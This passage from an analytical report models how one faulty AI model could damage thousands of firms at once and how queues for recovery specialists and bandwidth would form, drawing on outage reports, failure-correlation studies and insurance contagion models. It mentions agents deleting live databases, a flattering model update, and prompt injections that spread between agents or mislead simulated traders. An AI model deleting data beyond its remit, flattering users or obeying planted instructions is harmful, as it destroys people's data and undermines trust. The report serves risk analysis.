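Late on 19 October, a fault in Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, cut off access to DynamoDB in Northern Virginia. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services rely on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, engineers had corrected the fault by 2:25 the next morning, two hours and 37 minutes after it began. But customers could not reliably start new virtual servers until 1:50 that afternoon, more than eleven hours later.

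AWS runs the virtual servers it rents out on physical machines. A management system keeps a lease on each machine, a temporary record that it must keep renewing, and AWS starts new virtual servers only on machines with a current lease. The management system needed the DynamoDB database to renew the leases, so they gradually expired while the database was unreachable.

When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to set up new leases across the fleet. There were so many machines that attempts timed out before they finished. The system put them back in the queue, which grew longer, and soon it made no progress at all. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected computers in the management system, which emptied their queues. By 5:28, every machine had a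 lease again. New virtual servers then started, but many could not connect to the network properly because the system that sends out network settings had also built up a backlog. The backlog cleared at 10:36.

Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout. The outage was worst for customers who needed new ones, as a firm rebuilding its systems in the cloud would. Some of these customers got "insufficient capacity" errors even though the physical machines were there. Customers also could not open support cases through AWS's website for almost three hours.

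Here the rush came from AWS's own machines, which AWS could slow down. AWS would have less control over thousands of customers all trying to restore their systems as fast as possible.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

A metastable failure is an overload that persists after its trigger is gone. Bronson and colleagues introduced the idea in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) lists the October outage as an example.

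In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues simulate a server that stays overloaded after a surge in requests ends. The server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. If a client gets no answer within 5 seconds, it sends the request again, up to five times. The surge raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, after which the load returned to 5. The server did not recover in the remaining half hour, even though it had twice the capacity it needed for the normal load.

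The reason was its queue, which could hold 150 requests. At 10 requests a second, a request at the back of a full queue waits 15 seconds. The client times out after 5 seconds and sends the request again, so the server keeps answering expired requests while new copies keep the queue full. When the researchers limited the queue to 35 requests, the longest wait was 3.5 seconds, less than the timeout, and the server recovered.

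The backup provider's 1,000 customers could get stuck in much the same way. Suppose the provider's software cancels any restore that takes longer than seven days and makes the customer begin again. A customer restoring alone would finish in 22 hours and never notice this rule. But when all 1,000 restore together, each needs nine days, so every restore fails on the seventh day and starts over. The connection stays full and nobody gets their data back. Software that can resume an interrupted restore avoids this problem, but a provider might not learn that it needed it until many customers restored at once.

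Metastable failures are uncommon, but they cause a fair share of severe cloud outages. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studied 22 of them at 11 organizations, using public incident reports. It attributes at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to such failures. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and in more than half, engineers directly reduced the load, for example by refusing some requests. In a mass recovery, reducing the load would mean making some firms wait so that others could finish.

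Operators can also design against these failures. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) modeled a server that gets stuck under repeated requests. They found that it recovers if clients wait longer after each failed attempt, and that answering original requests before repeated ones can work even better. But they note that in reported incidents, operators could end a failure in progress only with drastic steps such as restarting the system.

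The outages in Huang and colleagues' study most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest took about three days. Delays of that length would not make many recoverable failures permanent. But they could add to a nine-day restore, and they would affect all the provider's customers at once.

### Which limit matters more after an AI failure

One could object that hardware hardly matters, because AI agents that fail mostly delete or corrupt data. PocketOS, docrocket-mad and Jason Lemkin all lost data on machines that kept running. An agent with access to a database can ruin the data in seconds but usually can't break the disk. Even Stryker, which had tens of thousands of devices erased, was fully operational within a month, during one of the worst hardware shortages in years. On this view, thousands of firms could fail together without needing many new machines.

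The objection seems mostly right, but it leaves out the need for storage space. Firms that are unsure what their agent changed will want to keep the damaged copy while they investigate. If the provider's 1,000 large customers all did so, they would need another 100,000 terabytes, or over 3,300 30-terabyte drives, not counting any spare copies. A large cloud company probably has that much room. A smaller host that cannot buy drives might have to ask its customers to delete the damaged data before restoring, and a bad restore would then leave them with nothing to go back to. Firms that cannot rule out an attacker may also want to rebuild on separate machines.

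Restore bandwidth is likely to matter more than spare hardware. Every firm that restores its data from an outside backup needs it, even if the firm's own machines survived, and otherwise unrelated customers of the same provider share it. The hardware shortage makes this worse, because a provider may need more servers, drives and network equipment to send data faster, and these take many months to arrive.

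But even bandwidth is a serious limit mainly for firms with a lot of data. A firm the size of the furniture wholesaler might copy its data in minutes. It would wait longer for someone who can tell whether a backup is clean or, as at PocketOS, find a recent one.

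## How one AI model's failure could strike many organizations at the same time

Responders, disks and bandwidth run short only when many firms need them at once. The argument's second premise is that one AI model could create that demand by failing at thousands of firms within a short period.

Many firms may use the same model, their agents may make the same mistakes, and those mistakes may do their damage in the same few days. Each of these claims can be true without the next, though people who worry about such failures often treat them as one. Failures overload recovery capacity only if they happen close together.

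Suppose 3,000 firms, including the furniture wholesaler, use agents built on one model to tidy their order databases. The model has a fault that makes it treat orders with dates in an old format as expired and delete them. Any of the 3,000 agents would make this mistake, so the firms' errors are correlated. If each firm encounters the old format only when it imports a certain supplier's records, which could happen on any day over two years, about four firms a day lose data. That is fewer than half as many a day as the four busiest law firms handled between them in 2018. The provider would probably also hear of the first few dozen cases and correct the model. If all 3,000 firms instead encounter the old format in a year-end clean-up on 1 January, they all lose data within about a day.

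Published warnings tend not to explain how a shared weakness would lead to simultaneous failures. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British financial regulation, lists an outage, a systematic bias and an exploited weakness as failures that would affect every firm relying on a model at the same time. This is true of an outage, but a biased model harms a firm only when the firm uses it for a decision that the bias affects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by over 100 experts, describes widely used models as single points of failure. It notes that a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it. This supports the claim that many firms share a weakness, but the passage doesn't estimate how many would fail or how quickly.

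### How many firms use the same model

A few companies supply most of the models that businesses pay for. Menlo Ventures estimates in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that Anthropic gets 55% of what companies spend on calling models from their own software, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that two companies take 70% of the coding market.

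The exact shares may be unreliable. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元* (岳, 2026) reports that Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic and based its report on a September survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. An earlier a16z survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes that a16z polled 100 executives and is an investor in OpenAI. Each investor's survey ranked a company it had invested in first, though the market also changed between the two surveys. Both surveys show a handful of providers receiving nearly all the spending.

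The number of firms matters more for recovery than the amount they spend. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment data from customers of Ramp, an American business card provider. In October, 44.8% of these customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but 1% of businesses accounted for 80% of the two providers' revenue. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI that month, compared with a median of about $10,200 among the top 1% of spenders. At $16 per employee, most firms are probably using AI mainly as a chatbot, which can't delete a database unless someone connects it to one.

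One provider also sells several models. In August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25% of the text that Ramp's customers paid to have models process, and Anthropic's Fable 5 for 6% (方, 2026, *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成*). The software that firms use to run their agents is less concentrated than spending on models. Of 162 enterprises that named their main agent platform, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

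A fault in one model would therefore reach far fewer firms than its provider's market share suggests, but it could still reach thousands. The United States has roughly six million firms with employees, and if only one in a thousand ran agents on the same model, that would be 6,000 firms.

### Whether agents make the same mistakes

In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write the same program, which decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five AI coding agents and 23 models, and had each model write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial 200 tests. The researchers then ran these 48 on the same million random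 inputs.

If program *i* fails on a share *p*ᵢ of inputs, and the programs fail independently, the chance that an input defeats at least two of them is

1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ) − Σ *p*ᵢ ∏(1 − *p*ⱼ),

where the last product covers every program *j* other than *i*. The formula subtracts the chance that no program fails and the chance that exactly one does. It predicted about 115 such inputs in the million. The researchers found 429, or 3.7 times as many. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake: they computed the circle that passes through three points, when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them.

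Using a different coding agent reduced shared failures only somewhat. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same agent, 34 of 52 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different agents. However, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, including all 11 from OpenAI's Codex, so a firm that switched agents might have avoided the fault.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains such overlaps with a formula for one model that writes software and another that checks it. Let *b*(*X*) be the chance that the first model makes an error in situation *X*, and *t*(*X*) the chance that the second misses it. Averaged over situations, the chance that an error gets past both is

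E[*b*(*X*)] E[*t*(*X*)] + Cov(*b*(*X*), *t*(*X*)).

The covariance is positive when both models tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each model fails in a random half of those and in no others. Each then fails 0.5% of the time, and both fail together once in 400 situations, compared with once in 40,000 if their failures were independent. Ghanem adds that models from different vendors may have learned from much the same public data, so buying from two vendors doesn't bring the covariance to zero.

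Two copies of one model share more failures than two different models do. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and scored how much each pair of solutions failed on the same tests, where zero means no more than chance. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Solutions from the same model scored higher than solutions from different models, and the gap was about twice as wide on edge cases. Many of the 12 models were small or fairly old, so the scores may not apply to the best current models.

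A study of simulated financial markets seems to suggest the opposite. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven models how they would trade in 64 scenarios. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how closely what was left of the trades agreed in each of the 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs agreed more. Sharing a provider made no significant difference (*p* = 0.39 with one measure of capability and 0.28 with another).

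The researchers conclude that using more providers would not remove the main cause of correlated behavior. Their evidence is weak. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four providers, and any seven of them include only three pairs from the same provider, so even a large effect of sharing a provider could easily go undetected. The study also compared different models, whereas the premise concerns thousands of copies of one model.

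Their formula for the error of a whole group is more useful here. If *N* agents have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as the group grows. In their data, about half of a single model's variance (0.010 of 0.021) would remain no matter how many models they averaged.

All these experiments gave every model the same inputs. Agents at different firms handle different inputs on most days, so thousands of firms can share a weakness for years without failing together. They would fail together only if something exposed all their agents to the same hard situation at about the same time.

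### Four routes to simultaneous failure

A model update is the most direct way for one failure to reach many organizations at once. Most firms use a model over the internet, so the provider can change it without the firms installing anything. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, gives this as an example of dependence on a few providers. The update deleted nobody's data, but a provider could also take a week to notice a subtler fault in how a model handles databases.

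Firms can protect themselves by asking for a fixed version of a model. This works until the provider retires that version, and then all the firms using it have to switch to another at around the same time.

Agents at many firms also read the same material and install the same software. Suppose the manual for a new version of a popular database package describes a "reset" command so vaguely that agents take it for a harmless restart, when it actually empties the database. Every firm whose agent installs the package that week is at risk, possibly including firms that use different models. An attacker could cause the same failure deliberately through prompt injection, planting text that an AI model mistakes for instructions. Trout and colleagues describe a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce, and prompt injections that spread from one agent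 to another. They add that attacks on weaknesses common to all agents have so far only been demonstrations.

Ross and colleagues directly tested the effect of a shared input in a simulated market, where some traders ran on one AI model and others bought and sold at random. When the AI traders read mixed news, prices followed the asset's true value more closely than with random traders alone. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same commentary in every round, all of it claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. In a market of AI traders only, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the error with random traders alone. This result is a little less surprising because the commentary also told the traders to use the lower value. The traders erred together because the researchers gave the false text to all of them in the same round.

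In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, treat both bad updates and poisoned software packages as a common trigger that hits every agent in a group. In their mathematical model, adding more agents does not reduce this risk. But they assume the common trigger and call their numbers illustrative, so the model can't be used to estimate how likely such a trigger is.

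A date can also trigger failures in many organizations at once, without an update or an attacker. An agent that has archived orders correctly every month since March has never done so across a change of year. On 1 January, thousands of copies could face that task within about a day, as each time zone passes midnight. Year-ends, leap days and changes in tax rates are also edge cases, the kind of input on which Nogueira and colleagues found the most overlap. Public events could also trigger simultaneous failures. If a large cloud service fails, thousands of agents will receive similar error messages within minutes, and some might try the same disastrous repair.

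Finally, many organizations may discover a slow fault at once. Suppose that over four months, a model wrongly merges the records of customers who share a surname and a street at 3,000 firms, until one firm notices and the provider warns the rest. The failure window is four months, but the calls for help arrive within a week. If the firms' backups were kept on a schedule like Railway's, none from before the fault would be left. However, these firms may be able to wait longer than most for help, since they have already worked with the bad records for months.

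### Why most firms might escape

Firms that share a model can give their agents different permissions. One may let its agent change the live database, while another only lets it draft emails. A fault in handling databases would not affect the second firm, so these differences must greatly reduce the number of victims. But the tasks vary less than one would expect from the number of firms. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and coding agents commonly edit files and run commands. Firms can also misjudge what they have allowed their agents to do, as PocketOS did with its access token.

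Providers can release updates in stages, so that a fault can be noticed before it reaches most customers. Suppose 100,000 firms use a model, 1% of them get the new version first, and the fault strikes each firm about once a month. Then about 33 firms fail on the first day, which should be enough to stop the release if somebody connects the reports. But a staged release in October will not reveal a fault that first occurs on 1 January. Staging a model's updates also does little against a vague manual or a planted instruction, because these can reach agents without any change to the model.

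A provider can also withdraw a faulty model, perhaps within hours of the first reports. This helps less if many firms' agents have already encountered the trigger. If each firm's agent encounters it at random, *r* times a day on average, the share of firms damaged after *t* days is 1 − e^(−*rt*). The table applies this formula to 10,000 firms whose agents have enough access to do the damage.

| How often an agent meets the trigger | Damaged if withdrawn after 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 1 week |
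|---|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 6,300 | 9,980 | 10,000 |
| Once a day | 410 | 2,200 | 9,990 |
| Once a month | 14 | 83 | 2,100 |

Testing before release would probably catch a fault that struck every hour, so the faults that reach customers are likely to have rarer triggers. Withdrawal within six hours works very well against those faults. It works much less well if the provider takes a week, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A provider may hesitate because withdrawal interrupts every customer's work. The formula assumes that firms encounter the trigger at different times. If the trigger is a date, most of the damage may be done before anyone reports the fault.

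Withdrawing a model doesn't restore any data, and it deprives firms of a tool they might have used for repairs. A developer also can't withdraw copies of an open model that firms run on their own machines. It can't push a bad update to those copies, so these firms are safer from the first route. Menlo Ventures puts open models at 19% of companies' usage, though some of that runs on servers that a host could switch off.

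Many firms already pay a second provider. In Kharazian's data, 56.8% of firms paid for some AI, while the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% of firms, or half of those paying for AI, must therefore have paid both. Trout and colleagues write that most application developers keep another provider's model ready as a backup. A backup lets a firm keep working when its main model stops responding, but it can't restore a database that the main model has already emptied.

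The second model would be more useful as a check before the damage is done. If a firm requires two models to agree before an agent deletes anything, a mistake by only one of them does no harm. Ron and colleagues tested something similar by letting three programs vote on each answer. Failures averaged 387 per million inputs for single programs and 131 for groups of three. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among three solutions from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 27% when all three solutions came from one model. Mixing models therefore seems worthwhile, but it would still let through many of the mistakes they share.

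Past incidents also count against the premise. The agents that destroyed data at PocketOS, Replit and elsewhere each affected one organization, usually for a local reason such as a misplaced token. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a cluster of failures in Amazon's online store in March 2026, after the company had required most of its engineers to use its coding agent Kiro. Those failures also stayed within one company. Internal documents linked them to AI-assisted changes, though Amazon publicly disputed that its tools were at fault.

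This record is evidence that most agent accidents have local causes. It is much weaker evidence about rare causes that affect many organizations at once, because agents have not been in heavy use for long. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, agents overtook people as the main users only in February 2026, and their traffic has since grown 37-fold, according to Menlo Ventures. If a destructive failure across thousands of firms happened once every ten years on average, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none in a given year. A year without one makes it unlikely that such failures happen every few months, but it is consistent with one every decade.

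### From lost service to destroyed data

When a widely used model fails everywhere at once, it will most likely stop responding. Work stops too, but the firms' data is intact, and the provider can get them all working again with one repair. A failure would destroy data at thousands of firms only if several further conditions were met.

Suppose 100,000 firms run agents on one model, 20% of them let the agent change live data, 22% of those meet the trigger before the provider withdraws the model, and checks stop 50% of the harmful actions. Then 2,200 firms lose data. If instead 10% let the agent change live data, 11% of those meet the trigger, and checks stop 75% of the harmful actions, only 275 do. These inputs are invented, but they show how sensitive the result is. Moderately better precautions at each step could turn an event that exhausts recovery capacity into one that responders could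 handle. The table lists the conditions that must all hold.

| Condition | Needed for loss of service? | Needed for destroyed data? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of firms run agents on one model, or on models with the same fault | Yes | Yes | Likely, given how few providers there are |
| The agents can delete or overwrite live data | No | Yes | True at PocketOS; the share of firms is uncertain |
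| An update, input, date or discovery affects the firms within a few days | Yes | Yes | Plausible by all four routes, but the destructive accidents described here struck one firm at a time |
| The harmful action gets past human approval, tests and other models | No | Yes | Ron and colleagues and Nogueira and colleagues found that different models share many mistakes |
| The agents act before the provider withdraws the model | No | Yes | Unlikely for rare, scattered triggers; likely for a shared date |
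| The firms cannot simply undo the action | No | Yes | Depends on the system; Railway's 48-hour delay covers deleted volumes but not commands inside a database |

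## How queues form when many organizations need help together

If an AI model destroys data at 2,200 firms, whether this overloads repair specialists depends on how much specialist work each firm needs and how much the available specialists can do in a week. The argument's third premise is that demand would exceed this capacity, so firms would have to queue.

Let *N* be the number of firms that fail, *h* the hours of specialist work each firm needs, and *C* the specialist hours available per week. If all the firms fail together, the total work is *Nh* hours, and the specialists finish the last firm after about

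*Nh*/*C* weeks.

The same formula can give the wait in days. In the village, 40 burst pipes at two hours each made 80 hours of work. The plumber could do ten hours a day, so the last household had to wait eight days.

### Five thousand firms at once

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 firms lose data and each needs 400 hours of specialist work, about what five responders provide in a month if each also handles a second case. The world has 500 teams of ten specialists, who each work 40 hours a week. Each team can restore one firm a week, and together the teams supply 200,000 hours a week.

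If the failures come evenly over a year, about 96 firms are hit each week. They keep 96 of the 500 teams busy, or 19%, and every firm gets a team immediately. The world would seem to have five times as many teams as it needs.

If all 5,000 firms fail on the same day, they need 2 million hours of work, which takes the teams ten weeks. The teams restore 500 firms each week, so the average firm is back after (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5 weeks. It spends 4.5 of those weeks waiting, and the repair takes the other one. A firm that failed alone would be back within a week.

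The total work is the same in both cases. When it is spread evenly over the year, the teams have 10.4 million hours to do 2 million hours of work. Most of those hours go unused, and the teams can't save them for when many organizations need help at once.

Whether all 5,000 firms can be restored in time depends on how long they can wait. If each must be back within *d* weeks, the teams can restore *Cd*/*h* firms in time, which here is 500*d*. With a four-week deadline, they would restore 2,000 firms and reach the other 3,000 too late.

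The formula works only when there are many more firms than teams. For a single firm, it gives about five minutes of working time, which would require all 5,000 specialists to work on that firm at once. With 275 firms, there is no queue because every firm gets a team on the first day. With 2,200 firms, the formula gives 4.4 weeks, but the work takes five because the last 200 firms get a team at the start of the fifth week.

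### What makes the wait longer or shorter

The time needed to finish work at the last firm is proportional to the number of firms and the work per firm, and inversely proportional to the number of teams. The table varies one quantity at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Change to the example | Last firm back after | Average firm back after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| 10,000 firms | 20 weeks | 10.5 weeks |
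| 1,000 firms | 2 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 800 hours per firm | 20 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 40 hours per firm | 1 week | About half a week |
| 1,000 teams | 5 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 100 teams | 50 weeks | 25.5 weeks |

The last row may be more realistic than the first, because *C* should include only the hours that specialists can spare for the mass failure. If 400 of the 500 teams are busy with other cases and can't leave them, only 100 remain, and the last firm waits almost a year. In October 2026, some response firms were already turning victims away. Teams could postpone some of their other work, though a client in the middle of a ransomware attack would not agree to wait.

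The work per firm, *h*, is probably the most uncertain quantity. Railway's engineers needed about thirty minutes to restore PocketOS's data. Five thousand similar cases would take 2,500 hours, which 100 engineers could finish in less than a week. A firm that has to find out which of its records an agent changed over four months could need far more than 400 hours. A shared fix would reduce *h* for every firm at once, so it can help more than any plausible number of extra specialists.

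Firms that escaped damage also add to the work. Suppose 20,000 other firms used the faulty model and each wants a specialist to spend 20 hours checking its systems. The checks take 400,000 hours, or two weeks of all the teams' time. If those firms call first, all 5,000 damaged firms wait two weeks longer.

A repair can also need several kinds of specialist. The formula then applies to each kind separately, and the slowest determines how long recovery takes. Suppose all 5,000 firms keep their databases with the same host, and 10 of the 400 hours have to come from the host's own engineers. If the host has 50 engineers, their share takes 25 weeks. Doubling the number of outside responders would not get the last firm repaired any sooner, because those teams would already spend much of that time waiting for the host's engineers.

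The order in which the teams take the firms changes the average recovery time, but not when the last firm recovers. Suppose half the firms need 100 hours of work and the other half need 700. The last firm is back after ten weeks in either order, but the average firm is back after 3.6 weeks if the teams take the small jobs first and 7.4 weeks if they take the large ones first.

### The length of the failure window

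Spreading the failures out shortens the queue, because the teams can finish work at some firms before others fail. If the 5,000 failures come evenly over *W* weeks, where *W* is at most ten, the firms can be divided into ten groups of 500, numbered 0 to 9 in the order they fail. Firms in group 0 get a team immediately. A firm in group *b* fails *bW*/10 weeks after its counterpart in group 0 and gets a team *b* weeks after that counterpart does. Its wait is therefore *b*(1 − *W*/10) weeks, and the average over the ten groups is 4.5(1 − *W*/10) weeks.

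| Failure window | Failures per day | Average wait for a team | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 5,000 on one day | 4.5 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 357 | 3.6 weeks | 7.2 weeks |
| 5 weeks | 143 | 2.25 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 71 | None | None |
| 1 year | 14 | None | None |

If a provider releases a faulty update over three days instead of one and does not stop the release, the queue hardly changes. The release has to be spread over weeks to make much difference.

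Real failures would not arrive so evenly. If 5,000 firms failed at random times during a year, the number of busy teams would usually stay within about 20 of its average of 96, so all 500 teams would practically never be busy at once. If the same firms failed at random times over ten weeks, nearly every team would be busy all the time, and some firms would have to wait whenever failures bunched together.

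### Models with unlimited repairers

Some models of recovery leave out the queue altogether, because they assume that there is always another repairer. Older work on power failures provides an example. Wei, Ji and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Stationary Random Process for Large-Scale Failure and Recovery of Power Distributions*, studied how a local power network failed and recovered during Hurricane Ike in 2008. Let λ*f*(*s*) be the rate of new failures at time *s*, and let *g*(*d* | *s*) be the probability density that a failure starting at *s* lasts for a time *d*. The rate of recoveries at time *t* is then

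λ*r*(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ λ*f*(*s*) *g*(*t* − *s* | *s*) d*s*.

The integral counts the earlier failures that have lasted just long enough to end at time *t*. When failures are independent, queueing theorists call this model an infinite-server queue. Wei and colleagues write that recovery "can occur right after failure" because the number of repairers is infinite.

If the number of failures doubles and *g* stays the same, the number of recoveries per day also doubles, so nobody waits longer. With one week per repair, this model predicts that all 5,000 firms will be back after one week, which would require 5,000 teams instead of the 500 in the example.

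Suppose *n* firms are down and *S* repair teams can each restore one firm a week. A model with unlimited teams predicts that *n* firms recover per week, while a model with a fixed number of teams predicts min(*n*, *S*). These predictions are the same as long as *n* is no larger than *S*. That is the case in the evenly spread year, when *n* is about 96, so a planner can't tell from the records of ordinary years which model is right. The predictions differ only in a mass failure, when the unlimited model greatly overestimates how many firms recover each week.

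It is reasonable to assume unlimited repairers when describing a storm that has already happened. Wei and colleagues let the length of a failure depend on when it began, and they found that failures at different times during Ike differed in length. If repair crews were overstretched at the height of the storm, the recorded durations already include the time spent waiting for them. But these durations are specific to Ike, so forecasting twice as many failures with the same durations amounts to assuming that twice as many crews would be available.

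### Insurers with a limit on the help they can give

This limit directly affects insurers because their cyber policies usually promise expert help as well as money. *Joint Research initiative on Cyber Risk* (2022) warns that an attack on many policyholders at once could use up an insurer's capacity to respond. Its example of a massive attack is WannaCry, ransomware that spread to more than 300,000 computers in May 2017.

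Hillairet and Lopez (2021), in *Propagation of cyber incidents in an insurance portfolio*, built a model to prepare insurers for cyberattacks that spread to many clients. It separately models the attack's spread through the world, its effect on one insurer's clients, and the response. They tried it on a simulated attack resembling WannaCry. In the model, each victim needs immediate assistance for a random length of time, as *Cyber-contagion model with network structure applied to insurance* (Hillairet, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) explains. An insurer can then estimate how many clients will need help on any given day and whether its responders will be overwhelmed.

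The spread follows a standard model of epidemics, which divides firms into those still exposed, those infected and those no longer contagious. In the version that Hillairet and Lopez (2022), in *Construction of massive cyberattack scenarios*, used, the number of new infections per day, leaving aside differences between industries, is

η(α + β*i*)*s*,

where *s* is the number of exposed firms and *i* the number of infected ones. The attackers themselves strike at rate α, and β measures how easily an infected firm passes the attack on. The factor η starts at 1 and falls when firms take precautions.

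In Hillairet and Lopez's scenario, attackers directly infect about 0.7% of firms on the first day, and each infected firm stays contagious for about a day. An insurer has 10,000 policies, and its clients can install complete protection once it becomes available, after three, five or seven days. A response after three days clearly lowered the peak number of clients who needed immediate help, but a slow one hardly lowered it, presumably because the attack lasted only about ten days and most of the victims were already infected. Hillairet and Lopez compare the insurer's responders to intensive care beds in a pandemic, and add that late help could make the damage considerably worse.

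Partial protection also worked better when it came early. If service companies, the largest group, halve their infection rate once 10,000 firms are infected, the total number of victims falls to 30% of what it would have been. If they wait until 50,000 firms are infected, it falls only to 46%. Other industries also benefit, because fewer service companies infect them.

The 2022 curves in effect use the unlimited-repairers method, because they show how many clients need help whether or not anyone is free to give it. An insurer can use them to foresee that it will run out of responders, but not to estimate how long the resulting queue would last.

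In *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023) model an insurer that can assist at most five policyholders a day, or 50 during a ten-day event. They chose five as an illustration and assumed that every attack needs the insurer's help.

In a Hawkes process, each event makes further events more likely for a while. Here the rate of new attacks at time *t* is

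λ(*t*) = λ₀ + Σ *a*e^(−δ(*t* − *V*ₖ)) + Σ *m*e^(−δ(*t* − *T*ᵢ)).

The constant λ₀ is the rate of attacks that have no trigger in the model. The first sum adds the effects of software vulnerabilities published at times *V*ₖ, and the second adds the effects of earlier attacks at times *T*ᵢ. Each effect fades at rate δ. Fitting the model to a public database of attacks gave a λ₀ of about 2.4 attacks a day, with each attack directly leading to *m*/δ = 0.36 further attacks on average. With these values, the expected number of attacks in ten days is about 66 if nobody reacts, 16 more than the insurer can handle.

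The insurer reacts on the third day, when the total number of attacks first exceeds the number it could have handled by then. From then on, newly published vulnerabilities have no effect. The researchers varied the strength of three other measures and ran 10,000 simulations of each case. Reducing the rate of unprovoked attacks, for example by making employees more careful, had the largest effect. Faster patching at earlier victims made little difference, probably because each victim led to so few others. When the insurer halved both the unprovoked attacks and the contagion from earlier victims, the total number of attacks was at most 49 in 99.5% of the simulations.

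An insurer can stay within a limit of 50 clients over ten days and still leave some waiting for days. If 50 called on the first morning, the last five would wait until the tenth day. Boumezoued and colleagues also call the ten-day total less realistic, and they repeated the analysis with a daily limit. The insurer could stay within the daily limit on average by cutting unprovoked attacks by about a third.

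The daily version also accounts for the backlog. By the end of the third day, the model predicts about 17 attacks, but the insurer has had capacity to help only 15 victims. Helping the other two during the remaining seven days leaves capacity for 4.7 new victims a day instead of 5. The result is much worse if the insurer reacts later. If it waited until the fifth day, it would have a backlog of about six and capacity for 3.8 new victims a day. Waiting until the seventh would leave capacity for only 1.7.

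The ceiling is still simple. Each victim takes up one place on one day, whether it needs twenty hours of help or two thousand, and waiting does not make a case harder. The model is useful mainly for showing how the date of the reaction is related to the size of the queue. It can't predict how large a queue a real insurer should expect.

### How far a contagion model fits a faulty AI model

Early containment works in these models partly because victims infect each other. A firm that quickly disconnects its infected computers protects the firms it would have infected next, which reduces later demand for help. But after an AI model fails, restoring the furniture wholesaler's database protects nobody else, because the other firms' agents have the same fault whether or not the wholesaler recovers.

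The epidemic equation can still describe part of such a failure. Setting β to zero removes contagion and leaves only the direct rate α. Without precautions, the share of firms damaged after *t* days is then 1 − e^(−α*t*), the same formula as for agents that each encounter a trigger at random. Withdrawing the model sets α to zero, which protects every firm that has not yet failed. It can therefore be more effective than containing an epidemic, where infected firms go on infecting others after the attackers stop.

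The fast response in the WannaCry-like scenario took three days, and it helped because the attack lasted about ten. But if a shared date triggers the failure, all the requests for help would reach the insurer at once, and the findings about early containment would be of little use.

Some AI failures would spread more like an epidemic. If one agent passes a planted instruction to another, cutting off the first victims would slow the spread. Failures can also spread through business relationships. Hillairet and colleagues note that their equations can describe firms that stop work because a supplier has stopped. Those firms would lose money, but most would have intact data and would not compete for the same specialists.

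It can be hard to tell from a list of incidents whether the victims infected each other or were hit by a common cause. Boumezoued and colleagues show this with simulated attacks. Each attack directly caused 0.71 others on average, and outside events caused many more. They estimated that average at 0.69 with a model that included the outside events, but at 1.04 with one that left them out, which would mean an epidemic that keeps itself going. An insurer that made this mistake after a faulty model update would try to isolate the victims instead of asking the provider to withdraw the update.

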